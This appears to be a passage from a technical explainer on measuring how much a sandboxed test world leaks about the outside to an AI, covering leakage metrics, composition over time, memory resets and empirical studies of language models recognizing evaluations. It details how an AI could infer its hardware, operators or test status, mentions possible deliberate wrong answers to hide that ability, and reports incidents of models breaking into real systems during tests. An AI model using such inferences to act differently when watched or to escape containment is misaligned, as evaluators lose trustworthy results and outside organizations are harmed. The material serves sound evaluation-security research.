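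Delta allows for observations that break the ratio. The sign satisfies this condition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of about 0.001. The lamp needs a delta of 1, which is no guarantee, so the new version separates the two cases. The fault that displays the operator's name once in a million runs needs a delta of one millionth. A small delta can therefore permit complete disclosure if it is rare, and builders who plan a million runs should expect it about once.

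The two numbers limit how well an AI can tell two worlds apart. Suppose it uses its observations to decide whether it is in a test. Its *detection rate* is the share of tests it recognizes, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary runs it mistakes for tests. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the following limit, together with a matching one for recognizing the other case:

detection rate ≤ e^ε · false-alarm rate + δ

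With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 0, an AI that raises false alarms in 5% of ordinary runs can recognize at most 5.5% of tests. The same inequality can be used to calculate a lower bound on epsilon from an AI's performance. An AI that relies on the clock recognizes 80% of tests and raises false alarms in 20% of ordinary runs, so with a delta of 0, epsilon must be at least ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which is also its exact value in this case. Poor performance by an AI proves much less, since a better way of using the same observations may exist.

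*f-differential privacy* replaces the two numbers with a curve. For each false-alarm rate α, the curve gives the lowest rate of missed tests that any method can achieve. The best method, according to a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is to compare the probabilities of the observation in the two worlds and decide by whether their ratio exceeds a threshold. A virtual world satisfies the guarantee if no pair of neighbours gives a miss rate below the promised curve *f*. Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025), in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*, give the curve that corresponds to a particular epsilon and delta:

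f(α) = max{ 0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α) }

The curve can contain detail that epsilon leaves out. Suppose an AI knows that its hardware is A or B and wants to find out which. With an epsilon of ln 7 and no delta, the formula allows a method that is wrong only 12.5% of the time in either case. The real clock reveals less, because one time in five it indicates C or D and the AI has to guess between A and B. The best method with equal error rates in the two cases is wrong 20% of the time. Fernandes and colleagues prove that for two secrets, comparing these curves is equivalent to determining which channel is safer against every possible observer, an ordering called refinement.

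### Equal epsilon, unequal leakage

Engineers who use local differential privacy usually fix epsilon and then choose whichever method gives the most accurate statistics. Gonze and colleagues examined seven such methods and found that, at the same epsilon, they can leak quite different amounts. The table applies their formulas to the hardware in the running example, comparing four displays that could replace the clock, all with an epsilon of ln 7. The last column assumes that the four types are equally likely.

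| Method | What the AI sees | Bayes capacity | Chance of guessing the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized randomized response | One type, correct with probability 0.7 | 2.80 | 70% |
| Symmetric unary encoding | Four lamps; the true type's is lit with probability 0.73, each other with 0.27 | 2.02 | 50% |
| Optimized unary encoding | Four lamps; the true type's is lit with probability 0.5, each other with 0.125 | 1.99 | 50% |
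| Binary local hashing | A random division of the types into two groups, and the name of one group, correct with probability 0.875 | 1.66 | 41% |

Someone who went by epsilon alone would consider these displays equally safe.

Epsilon is more reliable within a single design. Gonze and colleagues prove that for four of the seven methods, including the first three in the table, lowering epsilon never helps an observer, whatever their prior or goal. They found no such rule for binary local hashing and two related methods.

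Symmetric unary encoding always leaks at least as much as a method that adds Laplace noise to each lamp's brightness and switches on only the lamps above a threshold. Neither symmetric nor optimized unary encoding always leaks more than the other. With 50 possible secrets, the optimized kind has the higher Bayes capacity up to an epsilon of about 7, and the symmetric kind has the higher one beyond that. The optimized kind is optimized for the accuracy of the statistics, not for privacy.

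One channel can have a larger epsilon than another but a smaller Bayes capacity. The sign that never names the operator has an infinite epsilon and a Bayes capacity of about 1.001, while the clock has an epsilon of 1.95 and a Bayes capacity of 2.8.

### The cost of noise

An epsilon of 0 requires every row of the channel table to be the same, which is noninterference. Revealing any useful information about the outside requires a larger epsilon, and a small epsilon requires a lot of noise. Suppose the length of the day in a virtual world copies the true length of the day where the builders live, which could differ by up to 8 hours between the places on their list. To hide the place with an epsilon of 0.1, the standard recipe adds noise with an average size of 80 hours. It would be far better to give every day the same length, chosen independently of the outside. Noise is worth adding only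 where the AI needs to learn something real, such as what people value.

The type of noise also matters. Alvim and colleagues ask which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes, with an epsilon of ln 2. If every city is equally likely to be the answer, someone who sees the output of a method designed for numerical counts can name the right city 22% of the time. Their method, which treats all wrong answers alike, raises this to 29%.

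Training a language model with differential privacy adds noise to the training, which can lead the model to make false claims rather than merely lack facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-J on Wikipedia articles created after its original training data was collected, then asked it to write articles on the same subjects. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 31.6% after differentially private training with an epsilon of 8, and 32.9% without any training on these articles. The noise spread the model's predictions over more alternatives, including wrong ones.

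The same researchers taught a smaller model invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise for an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. An epsilon of 13 is a very weak formal guarantee, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 400,000. But epsilon is an upper limit for the worst case, and a model can learn far less than that limit allows.

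Builders can reduce the distortion by protecting only the information that needs it. Ganesh and colleagues limited how often each secret appeared in the training data according to how much protection it required. They needed about an eighth as much noise as when they trained on the whole dataset.

Adding noise only during tests can also reveal what it is meant to hide, because an AI that notices the noise knows it is in a test. To prevent this, the builders would have to add the same noise in ordinary use, where it could make the AI worse at its work.

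## How leakage adds up over time

An AI can observe a virtual world repeatedly by rereading the clock, trying experiments, or running in the same world many times. Adding up the leakage from each observation can give the wrong total, because a later observation may repeat an earlier one or reveal what the earlier one meant.

### Reading the clock again

Suppose the secret is the hardware type, with four equally likely values, and the AI reads the clock twice. Each reading is right with probability 0.7, and the errors are independent. The readings agree 52% of the time, because both are right with probability 0.49 and both indicate the same wrong type with probability 0.03. The AI is then 0.49/0.52, or 94%, sure of the type, and 0.41 bits of uncertainty remain. When the readings disagree, each of the two indicated types has a probability of 44%, and 1.54 bits remain. The average is

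0.52 × 0.41 + 0.48 × 1.54 = 0.95 bits

so the Shannon leakage is 2 − 0.95 = 1.05 bits, compared with 0.64 for one reading.

A second reading doesn't change the Bayes capacity. The channel table for two readings has 16 columns. The largest entry is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in the four columns where the readings agree, and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 in the other twelve. These column maximums add up to 4 × 0.49 + 12 × 0.07 = 2.8, the same as for one reading.

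This happens because the second reading never gives the AI a reason to change its guess. If the readings agree, the AI keeps its first guess. If they disagree, the two types are equally likely, so switching wouldn't improve its chances. A third reading can break the tie, which raises the Bayes capacity to 3.304, or 1.72 bits.

| Readings | Shannon leakage | Logarithm of Bayes capacity | Chance of a correct guess | Epsilon |
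|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 bits | 1.49 bits | 70% | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.05 bits | 1.49 bits | 70% | 3.89 |
| 3 | 1.33 bits | 1.72 bits | 83% | 5.84 |
| 5 | 1.66 bits | 1.86 bits | 91% | 9.73 |

A second reading can still help an AI that has a cautious option. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between an attack on one type of hardware and a general attack, the general attack is worth 5 instead of 4. A second reading then raises the AI's expected gain from 7 to 7.3, because the AI can use the general attack whenever the readings disagree.

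As readings accumulate, both leakage measures approach 2 bits, the entropy of the hardware type. In *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024) prove that many leakage measures, including these two, approach their limits exponentially fast when an observer makes independent observations of the same kind. The speed depends on the two secrets that are hardest to tell apart. For the clock, after many readings, each further reading reduces the chance of a wrong guess by a little over a quarter.

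The average leakage never falls, but the AI in a particular run can become less certain. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, half the people in a survey have a criminal record, and a privacy program reverses each answer with probability 1/6. An observer who sees "no" is 5/6 sure that the person has no record. If an independent second report of the same answer is "yes", the two reports cancel out and the observer is back at 50%.

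All these figures assume that the clock makes a new error at each reading. If the builders draw the error once and keep it, every later reading is the same and the leakage about the hardware stays at 0.64 bits. They would have to keep the same error in later runs too, since an AI that remembers several runs could otherwise average their readings.

### Rules for adding leakage

For Shannon leakage, the chain rule gives the exact total for two observations:

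I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

The last term is what the second observation reveals to someone who has already seen the first. If the errors are independent, this is at most what the second observation would reveal alone, so the sum of the separate leakages is an upper bound on the total. For two clock readings, the bound is 1.29 bits and the actual total is 1.05 bits.

Without independence, the sum can be far too low. In the earlier example, the display masks the hardware type with a random key. Neither the masked number nor the key leaks anything alone. But if the world shows the key on Monday and the masked number on Tuesday, the AI can work out the hardware type, even though builders who checked each day's display separately would find no leak.

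*Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) gives a rule for capacity that covers this case. The min-capacity of the whole sequence is at most the sum of the min-capacities of the steps, each calculated for the most revealing history that could precede it. In the example, the steps count as 0 and 2 bits. If no step depends on earlier observations, the builders can add the ordinary min-capacities.

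*Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) proves a similar rule for an AI that only has to tell two worlds apart. The AI's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. If no session can add more than one percentage point to this advantage, whatever happened in earlier sessions, ten sessions can add at most ten points.

Such sums can exceed the most that the secret can leak. For two clock readings, the min-capacities add up to 2.97 bits, but a secret with four values can leak at most 2. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) reports the same problem for six copies of a channel with a shared ten-valued secret. When one setting was chosen poorly, the upper bound on min-entropy leakage exceeded the maximum possible, about 3.3 bits. For larger random channels, the gap between the upper and lower bounds widened as the number of channels grew.

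Epsilon has no ceiling. Two readings of A are 49 times as likely on hardware A as on hardware B, so the epsilons add exactly, and each further reading adds another 1.95. If a small chance of failure δ′ is acceptable, the *advanced composition theorem* can give a lower total. As *Fast-MWEM* (2026) states it, *k* uses of a method with a given epsilon have a total epsilon of at most

ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + 2kε²

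When epsilon is small, the first term initially dominates, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. For the clock, epsilon is so large that plain addition gives the lower total.

Two papers from December 2025 give tighter bounds on total leakage. Fernandes and colleagues combine whole curves of error rates instead of single epsilons. An epsilon of 3.89 allows an AI to tell hardware A from hardware B with an error rate of 2% in each case. But with two real clock readings, the best method with equal error rates is wrong 14% of the time, because the readings often indicate C or D, or conflict with each other. Makur and Singh's correction for overlap improves on simply adding min-capacities if a noisy step lies between the secret and the later observation, and if some combination of the first observation and that step's result can occur under every secret.

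### Observers that choose where to look

An AI may also choose its next observation based on the last one. Boreale and Pampaloni compare such adaptive strategies with fixed plans, which list every action in advance. In one of their examples, one of *N* envelopes contains a secret and each of the others contains a note identifying that envelope. An adaptive observer needs to open at most two envelopes, while an observer with a fixed plan ignores the notes and may have to open *N* − 1.

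They also prove a limit on this advantage. A fixed plan can match an adaptive strategy if it includes every action the strategy might use and repeats each as many times as the strategy has steps. The order of the actions doesn't affect the observer's final beliefs, so the longer plan reveals everything the adaptive observer could have seen. If the answers are deterministic, the plan needs each action only once. For example, the ten "at most" questions that identify one of 1,024 serial numbers are chosen adaptively. A fixed plan that always finds the number needs all 1,023 possible questions, which is exactly the limit.

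With unlimited time, the two kinds of observer reach the same limit on what they can learn. That limit depends on which secrets produce the same probabilities of observations under every available action, because no strategy can tell those secrets apart. In the running example, the sixteen pairs of hardware and operator form four groups, one for each type of hardware. An AI that can only read the clock will therefore never learn more than 2 of the 4 bits, however it schedules its readings.

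If a world offers few actions, builders can test it with a fixed plan that tries every action. Boreale and Pampaloni do this with a hospital table of ten patients. An attacker who wants to identify one of them can ask for the patient's postcode, age and discharge date. One adaptive strategy with two questions gains 2.45 bits, and asking all three gains 2.92 bits, the most any strategy can gain.

Leakage over time is hard to calculate in a rich virtual world because there are so many possible actions. When a short formula describes a system with a huge number of actions, even deciding whether any single action leaks anything is NP-hard. The best strategy of a given length can be found by working backwards from the last step, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length. The results also assume that the system has no memory, so an action never affects later answers.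 This assumption fails in a virtual world where an AI can open a door or break a machine and so change what it sees next.

### Filters between the outside and the world

Repeated readings give the AI several views of the same secret. In a series of channels, by contrast, each channel sees only the output of the one before. A filter that processes information before it enters the virtual world is the second channel in such a series. If the AI sees the clock only through a filter that is as unreliable as the clock itself, the displayed type is right with probability

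0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52

The Shannon leakage falls from 0.64 to 0.24 bits, and the min-capacity from 1.49 to 1.06 bits.

By the data-processing inequality, a filter can't increase the leakage about the original secret, as long as its behavior depends only on its input. A filter that removes more material during tests breaks this condition. A stronger rule limits the min-capacity of channels in series to that of the lowest-capacity channel. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) presents bounds on leakage for channels in series, repeated runs and adaptive combinations.

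Builders still have to measure leakage about the right secret. Suppose a server log always reads "quiet" during a test but reads "busy" 40% of the time in ordinary use, and tests and ordinary use are equally likely. A filter shows the AI the log entry, but swaps "quiet" and "busy" a quarter of the time. The AI's best guess about the log is "quiet" whatever it sees, so the min-entropy leakage about the log is zero. But the AI's chance of correctly guessing whether this is a test rises from 50% to 60%.

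A filter can also invalidate a guarantee about how often large leaks occur. In an example from Saeidian and colleagues, the secret has four equally likely values. Nine times out of ten, the observation multiplies the probability of any value by at most 10/9, a leakage of 0.15 bits. Otherwise it reveals the secret completely. A filter then merges each revealing observation with an ordinary one. The Bayes capacity falls from 1.4 to 1.2, but every observation now leaks 0.26 bits, so the builders can no longer guarantee a leakage of at most 0.15 bits in 90% of runs.

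### The builders' revisions

Builders who watch the AI and change its world create another way for information from the outside to reach it. This is hard to avoid if Babcock and colleagues are right that developers are very unlikely to get a safe system right on the first try.

For example, an AI might write the names of the four possible operators on four walls. If a worried builder erases only the correct name, the AI learns who the operator is, a gain of 2 bits. The AI got this information by giving the builder something to react to, since nothing in the original world revealed it.

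A revision adds no information if the builders derive it from the AI's behavior by a rule that doesn't depend on the secret, such as erasing every name that appears on a wall. The AI could have predicted the result, so it learns nothing new about the operator from the revision. The timing of revisions must also follow such a rule, because revisions that arrive only during office hours give the AI evidence of the builders' time zone.

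When the builders use their own judgment, they can still bound the leakage by counting their options. A choice among eight prepared versions of the world leaks at most 3 bits, and twenty such choices leak at most 60. Leaving the world alone counts as one of the options, because the AI can learn from the lack of a reaction. If the builders write new material instead of choosing from a list, the bound grows with the length of what they write.

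### Resetting the AI's memory

If the builders erase the AI's memory after each run, it can't combine readings from different runs. An AI that reads the clock once in each of five runs and remembers all five readings can identify the hardware 91% of the time. With a reset after each run, it is right only 70% of the time in any one run. The builders can then count leakage separately for each run, as long as nothing else carries information between runs.

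Notes and altered objects in the virtual world can carry information from one run to the next, so the builders have to restore the world as well as the AI. Training can carry it too. If the builders train the AI on its earlier runs, its parameters may retain what it saw even after they delete its notes. If they publish transcripts that later enter a successor's training data, the successor can pool the readings from every run.

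A reset also leaves the builders' revisions in place. After twenty choices among eight options each, the current world may be one of 8²⁰ (2⁶⁰) possible worlds. An AI with no memory sees only the latest version, but that version can still leak up to 60 bits about the outside. To remove this information, the builders would have to restore an earlier version, which would bring back any faults they had since repaired.

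Erasing an AI's memory after each run also doesn't protect against many separate attempts. If an AI has one chance in a thousand of guessing a password in each run, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand runs succeeds. No single AI has learned much, but one correct guess may be enough. Erasing the AI's memory afterwards can't undo what it did with the password.

### Keeping a running budget

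To keep a leakage budget, builders choose how to measure leakage and set a maximum total for everything an AI can remember. Before each new observation or revision, they calculate the most it could leak given what the AI has already seen. If adding this amount to the running total would exceed the maximum, they withhold the observation.

Leakage can be counted separately for each fact about the outside. *SafeTab-P* (2025), a description of the privacy protection for part of the 2020 US Census, proves a suitable rule for a variant of differential privacy. If each record contributes to at most three of the published tables, and every table has the same privacy loss, the total is three times that loss, however many tables there are. Likewise, if the hardware influences only three of a hundred signs in a virtual world, only those three count towards the hardware budget, though it is difficult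 to know that the hardware doesn't influence the other 97.

*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) studies two tools for tracking total leakage. A *privacy odometer* reports a running upper bound on the total loss, and a *privacy filter* determines when to stop. Either tool can work from the rules fixed in advance, the methods actually used, or the actual outputs. In a virtual world, these correspond to the world's design, a record of which instruments the AI used, and a record of the readings it received. The paper proves that each additional kind of information can improve the accounting by an arbitrarily large amount. For instance, if a harmful display is possible but rare, builders who check the readings can let the run continue until one appears, while builders who know only the design must allow for it from the start.

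However, stopping in response to the readings is risky because the decision whether to stop can also reveal something. Suppose the builders stop a run as soon as the AI is more than 90% sure of the true hardware. An AI that reads A twice is 94% sure of A. If it knows the rule and the run continues, it can conclude that the hardware isn't A. Taylor and colleagues warn that even natural-looking rules based on actual outputs can break the guarantee.

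Calculating total leakage from only the methods chosen so far can also be unsafe. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) describes an obvious filter that combines the error curves of those methods and stops when the result crosses a set limit. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) shows that this filter doesn't generally keep leakage within the limit when earlier outputs influence the choice of later methods. The actual leakage exceeds the intended amount by at most a logarithmic factor, which grows with the number of rounds.

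A worst-case budget runs out quickly even when each observation reveals very little. Suppose an AI considers a test and ordinary use equally likely, and each second it gets an independent clue that is right 50.25% of the time. Each clue has an epsilon of 0.01, so adding the epsilons uses up a total budget of 1 in 100 seconds. Advanced composition, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, extends this to a little over five minutes. By then the AI can guess correctly only about 54% of the time. Simple addition gives such a short limit because it allows for all 100 clues pointing the same way, which practically never happens.

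The budget is pessimistic, but the builders still can't ignore it. After a day of such clues, an AI that picks the answer most of them point to is right about 93% of the time.

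## Estimating leakage by experiment: can a model tell a test from the real world?

The leakage figures so far come from a complete channel table, which nobody can write down for a rich virtual world. The table needs a column for each possible observation, and a world that shows an AI a single page of text has more possible observations than there are atoms in the universe. Builders can still estimate leakage by analyzing the world's code, or by running the world many times and recording what it shows.

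### Counting outputs in program code

Counting a deterministic program's possible outputs is enough to find its capacity, and a tool can count them without running the program on every possible secret. The tool translates the program into a logical formula and uses a solver, software that searches for values satisfying a formula, to find one possible output. It then adds a condition that excludes this output and runs the solver again, repeating until the solver proves that there are no more.

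*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (Phan, 2015) presents faster methods for this kind of counting. An earlier technique tested whether a program had more than N outputs by analyzing N + 1 copies of it at once, which soon takes more computation than is practical. Phan's methods cut the analysis time for C programs from the Linux kernel from hours to a few seconds.

Builders could use such a tool on the parts of a world's code that handle facts about the outside. For example, the code might read the processor's name only once, to set its animation speed. If the tool finds three possible animation speeds, this code leaks at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, however many processor names there are. The count covers only the outputs in the formula, so it misses any leak through the processor's actual speed.

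Some counting tools can handle programs with thousands of lines, but a count gives only a coarse upper limit on Shannon leakage, as Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018) note in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*. For Smith's all-or-nothing program, the count gives about 61 bits, while the Shannon leakage under a uniform prior is 8.17 bits. Biondi and colleagues built HyLeak, a tool that estimates Shannon leakage more closely and also works for programs that make random choices. It splits a program into components, analyzes some exactly, and runs the others many times to sample their behavior. It then combines the results into one estimate with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value.

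### Guessing from recorded runs

Analyzing code doesn't help if the leak comes from the hardware, or if nobody has access to the code. The builders can instead run the world with known secrets and record the observations. The simplest method is to count how often each observation occurs with each secret and use these frequencies as the channel table. This works well for a clock with four readings. But if there are millions of possible observations, most of them never occur in the recordings, and the table gives no basis for guessing the secret when a new one appears.

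*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) instead uses a simple form of machine learning. Its *nearest-neighbor* method finds the recorded observation most similar to the new one and guesses the secret that produced it. If a response takes 10.3 milliseconds, and the closest recorded time is 10.2 milliseconds on hardware A, the method guesses A. A second version takes a majority vote among several neighbors and also works for continuous quantities such as time. With enough recordings, the error rate approaches the *Bayes risk*, the lowest error rate any guesser can achieve. One minus the Bayes risk is the best guesser's chance of being right, which is used to calculate min-entropy leakage.

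Cherubin and colleagues compared the methods on artificial systems whose true Bayes risk they knew. The table gives the number of recorded examples each method needed to come within 5% of that risk. In the last system the true risk is zero, so the target was an error rate below 5%.

| System | Frequency counting | Nearest neighbor | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, smooth noise; 100 secrets, 10,000 observations | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
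| Heavier, smooth noise; same size | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| System designed to mislead the neighbor methods; 2 secrets, 10,000 observations | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

The neighbor methods do well when similar observations tend to come from the same secret. In the system designed to mislead them, adjacent observations always come from different secrets. On a small system with randomly chosen probabilities, all the methods needed 10,070 examples for a very precise estimate. The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning implies that no method is the fastest for every channel. Cherubin and colleagues therefore run several methods and keep the one whose estimate stabilizes first.

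Cherubin and colleagues also analyzed response times from the chips in European passports. Small timing differences had once let an eavesdropper recognize a particular passport, and researchers had proposed a delay to hide them. An older tool, leakiEst, found no evidence of a remaining leak in two of four datasets. On those two, the new method correctly guessed whether it was the same passport 51% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cherubin and colleagues point out that a working guesser demonstrates that an attack exists. But the 51% is weak evidence, because each dataset had only about 1,000 examples, and someone guessing by coin toss 1,000 times would be right at least 51% of the time in more than a quarter of attempts. The 54% is harder to attribute to luck, but the method doesn't provide confidence intervals that would settle the question.

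### Learning which action pays best

An AI may care more about choosing a good action than about identifying the secret. Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) estimate the highest expected gain an observer could achieve under a given gain function in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*. Gains usually jump from one value to another instead of changing smoothly, which makes it difficult to train a neural network on a gain function directly. Romanelli and colleagues get around this by copying the training examples. If one action would have gained 5 in a recorded run and another would have gained 1, they pair the observation with the first action five times and with the second once. A classifier trained on these pairs learns which action occurs most often with each observation, which is also the action with the highest expected gain.

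In the earlier example, an attack designed for the right hardware is worth 10 and a general attack is worth 4. If the clock indicates A in 100 runs, the hardware is A in about 70 of them. These 100 runs produce 700 copies of the attack on A, 100 copies of each of the other three specialized attacks, and 400 copies of the general attack. The classifier learns to choose the attack on A after this reading, which gives an expected gain of 7.

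Copying examples can make a dataset very large. Builders who can run the world with any secret they choose can instead draw new examples in proportion to the gains, but this adds noise and is usually less accurate.

Romanelli and colleagues tested their approach in four experiments. For each size of training set, they trained on five datasets and checked each result on 50 others.

| Task | Secrets | Possible observations | Training examples |
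|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a number from a noisy reading, with two guesses | 10 | 16,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Guess a person's location, with partial credit for near misses | 400 | 400 | 100 to 10,000 |
| Tell whether a patient's record is in a heart-disease database | 2 | Noisy counts for five levels of severity | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Find the seventh bit of a password from a delayed response | 2¹²⁸ | 128 | 10,000 to 50,000 |

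Neural networks were generally more accurate than nearest-neighbor methods, and both were far more accurate than frequency counting on the first task. An observer who makes the best use of the reading in that task succeeds within two guesses 89.2% of the time. Frequency counting did well on the location and password tasks, which have few possible observations. The password task was easy despite the 2¹²⁸ possible passwords, because the observer only has to choose between two values of one bit.

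Estimates from experiments can miss rare leaks. Romanelli and colleagues describe a password checker that reveals only whether a guess succeeded. A successful guess would almost certainly never appear in the training data, so their method would estimate the expected gain as zero, even though the true gain could be large if success is valuable enough. Builders who rely on recorded runs could also miss a fault that displays the operator's name once in a million runs.

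### Why a trained guesser gives a lower bound

A trained guesser can't beat the best possible guesser, so its success rate on new runs gives a lower bound on the best guesser's success rate, and therefore on the leakage. Frequency counting doesn't guarantee a lower bound. It tends to overestimate the leakage because an observation that appears only once in the data seems to identify its secret with certainty. In a test by Cherubin and colleagues with real location data, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. Their guesser estimated 1.86 bits, while leakiEst, which counts frequencies, estimated 2.59.

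The lower bound can still be slightly too high if the guesser happens to be lucky in the runs used to test it. Romanelli and colleagues give a formula for the number of new runs that is enough to rule this out. To measure a guesser's success rate to within one percentage point, with a 5% chance of a larger error, it is enough to have

(2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.01/3) / 0.01² × ln(2/0.05) ≈ 18,700 runs

Here 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a result that is either right or wrong. The number doesn't depend on how many observations the world can produce, so builders can test a guesser on a page of text as easily as on a clock.

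Showing that no better guesser exists is much harder, because the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible observations. Issa and colleagues prove that estimating maximal leakage from samples is feasible only if one knows a lower bound on the probability of the rarest secret. A secret that never occurs in the sample could produce an observation that no other secret produces, and the data would not show it.

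A successful guesser can therefore prove that a world leaks, but a failure to guess is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The builders can also record runs only under outsides they can create. They can run the world on four types of hardware, but not under different laws of physics.

### Turning a detection score into bits

The secret that researchers have studied most is whether an AI is in a test or in real use. Suppose the two are equally likely, and a guesser is right with probability *a* in both cases. The guesser works out its answer from the observation, so by the data-processing inequality, the observation leaks at least as much as the answer does:

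Shannon leakage ≥ 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

min-entropy leakage ≥ log₂(2a)

epsilon ≥ ln( a / (1 − a) )

The bound on epsilon assumes delta is zero. The table gives these minimums for several success rates. Those for 80% match the figures found earlier for a single clock reading.

| Right on both kinds | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.41 |
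| 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.68 bits | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.85 bits | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits | 4.60 |

Average accuracy can understate epsilon if the guesser does better on one kind than on the other. Suppose it recognizes 95% of tests but mistakes 40% of real use for tests, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. It answers "real use" 60% of the time in real use and 5% of the time in tests, so epsilon is at least ln 12, or 2.48. If it were right 77.5% of the time on both kinds, we could conclude only that epsilon is at least 1.24.

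Studies of language models usually report a different figure, AUROC, which is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. The guesser gives each transcript a score for how likely it is to be a test. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

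AUROC isn't the same as accuracy, but it implies a minimum accuracy. Let J be the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at any cutoff. The detection rate is then never more than J above the false-alarm rate, so the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. The average accuracy at the best cutoff is (1 + J)/2. Combining the two gives

accuracy ≥ 1 − √( (1 − AUROC) / 2 )

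For example, an AUROC of 0.89 implies that some cutoff is right at least 77% of the time on average, which means the min-entropy leakage is at least 0.61 bits. If the scores for tests and for real use followed bell curves of equal width, the accuracy would be about 81%.

### Do language models recognize tests?

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading language models to identify which came from tests and which from real use. The highest AUROC was 0.83 across all transcripts and 0.95 for agentic ones, in which a model carries out a task with tools. By the formula above, these scores imply a min-entropy leakage of at least 0.50 and 0.75 bits, respectively.

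*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and changes to the method. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of twelve models answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that classed it as a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had a higher AUROC than the same company's older models. Four models with openly available weights had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81.

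The study also shows why such scores are lower bounds. The transcripts contain the same information whichever questions the researchers ask, but the score depends on the questions. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well for one model, GPT-4.1, and used them for every model. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model separately, and found that using a fixed set instead could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

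Scores could also be too high if the tests and the real-use transcripts come from different models, because a guesser can partly succeed by recognizing which model wrote a transcript. The result then includes leakage about the writer's identity, not just about whether the transcript is a test. Li and colleagues had six models write and judge real-use transcripts in every combination, with about 50 transcripts for each pair. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores. Having the judging model rewrite up to the last nine messages didn't remove the effect. The researchers recommend taking real-use transcripts from the same family of models as the judge. Their real-use transcripts also come from public sources, which may not resemble companies' private traffic.

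Li and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound on a model's awareness of tests, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The result is also a lower bound on leakage, because the observation may contain more information than the model can extract. But the upper bound assumes that the model answers honestly. A model could hide its ability by deliberately giving wrong answers, and Li and colleagues did not test for this.

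Instead of asking a model whether it is being tested, researchers can read its written reasoning during the test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a research organization, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in some tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds on how often models recognize a test, since a model can recognize one without saying so. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

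Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, a probe could separate test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, so the information reaches the model's internal state even if the model never mentions it. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

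None of these methods establishes that a model will behave differently because it recognizes a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which changing the internal activity linked to test awareness also changed safety-relevant behavior. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, finds that detecting a test, changing behavior and being controllable can diverge substantially.

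### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. It found a fourth in August, and no others as serious in a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts. All four happened in cybersecurity tests in which the model was asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from an incident that AISI reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

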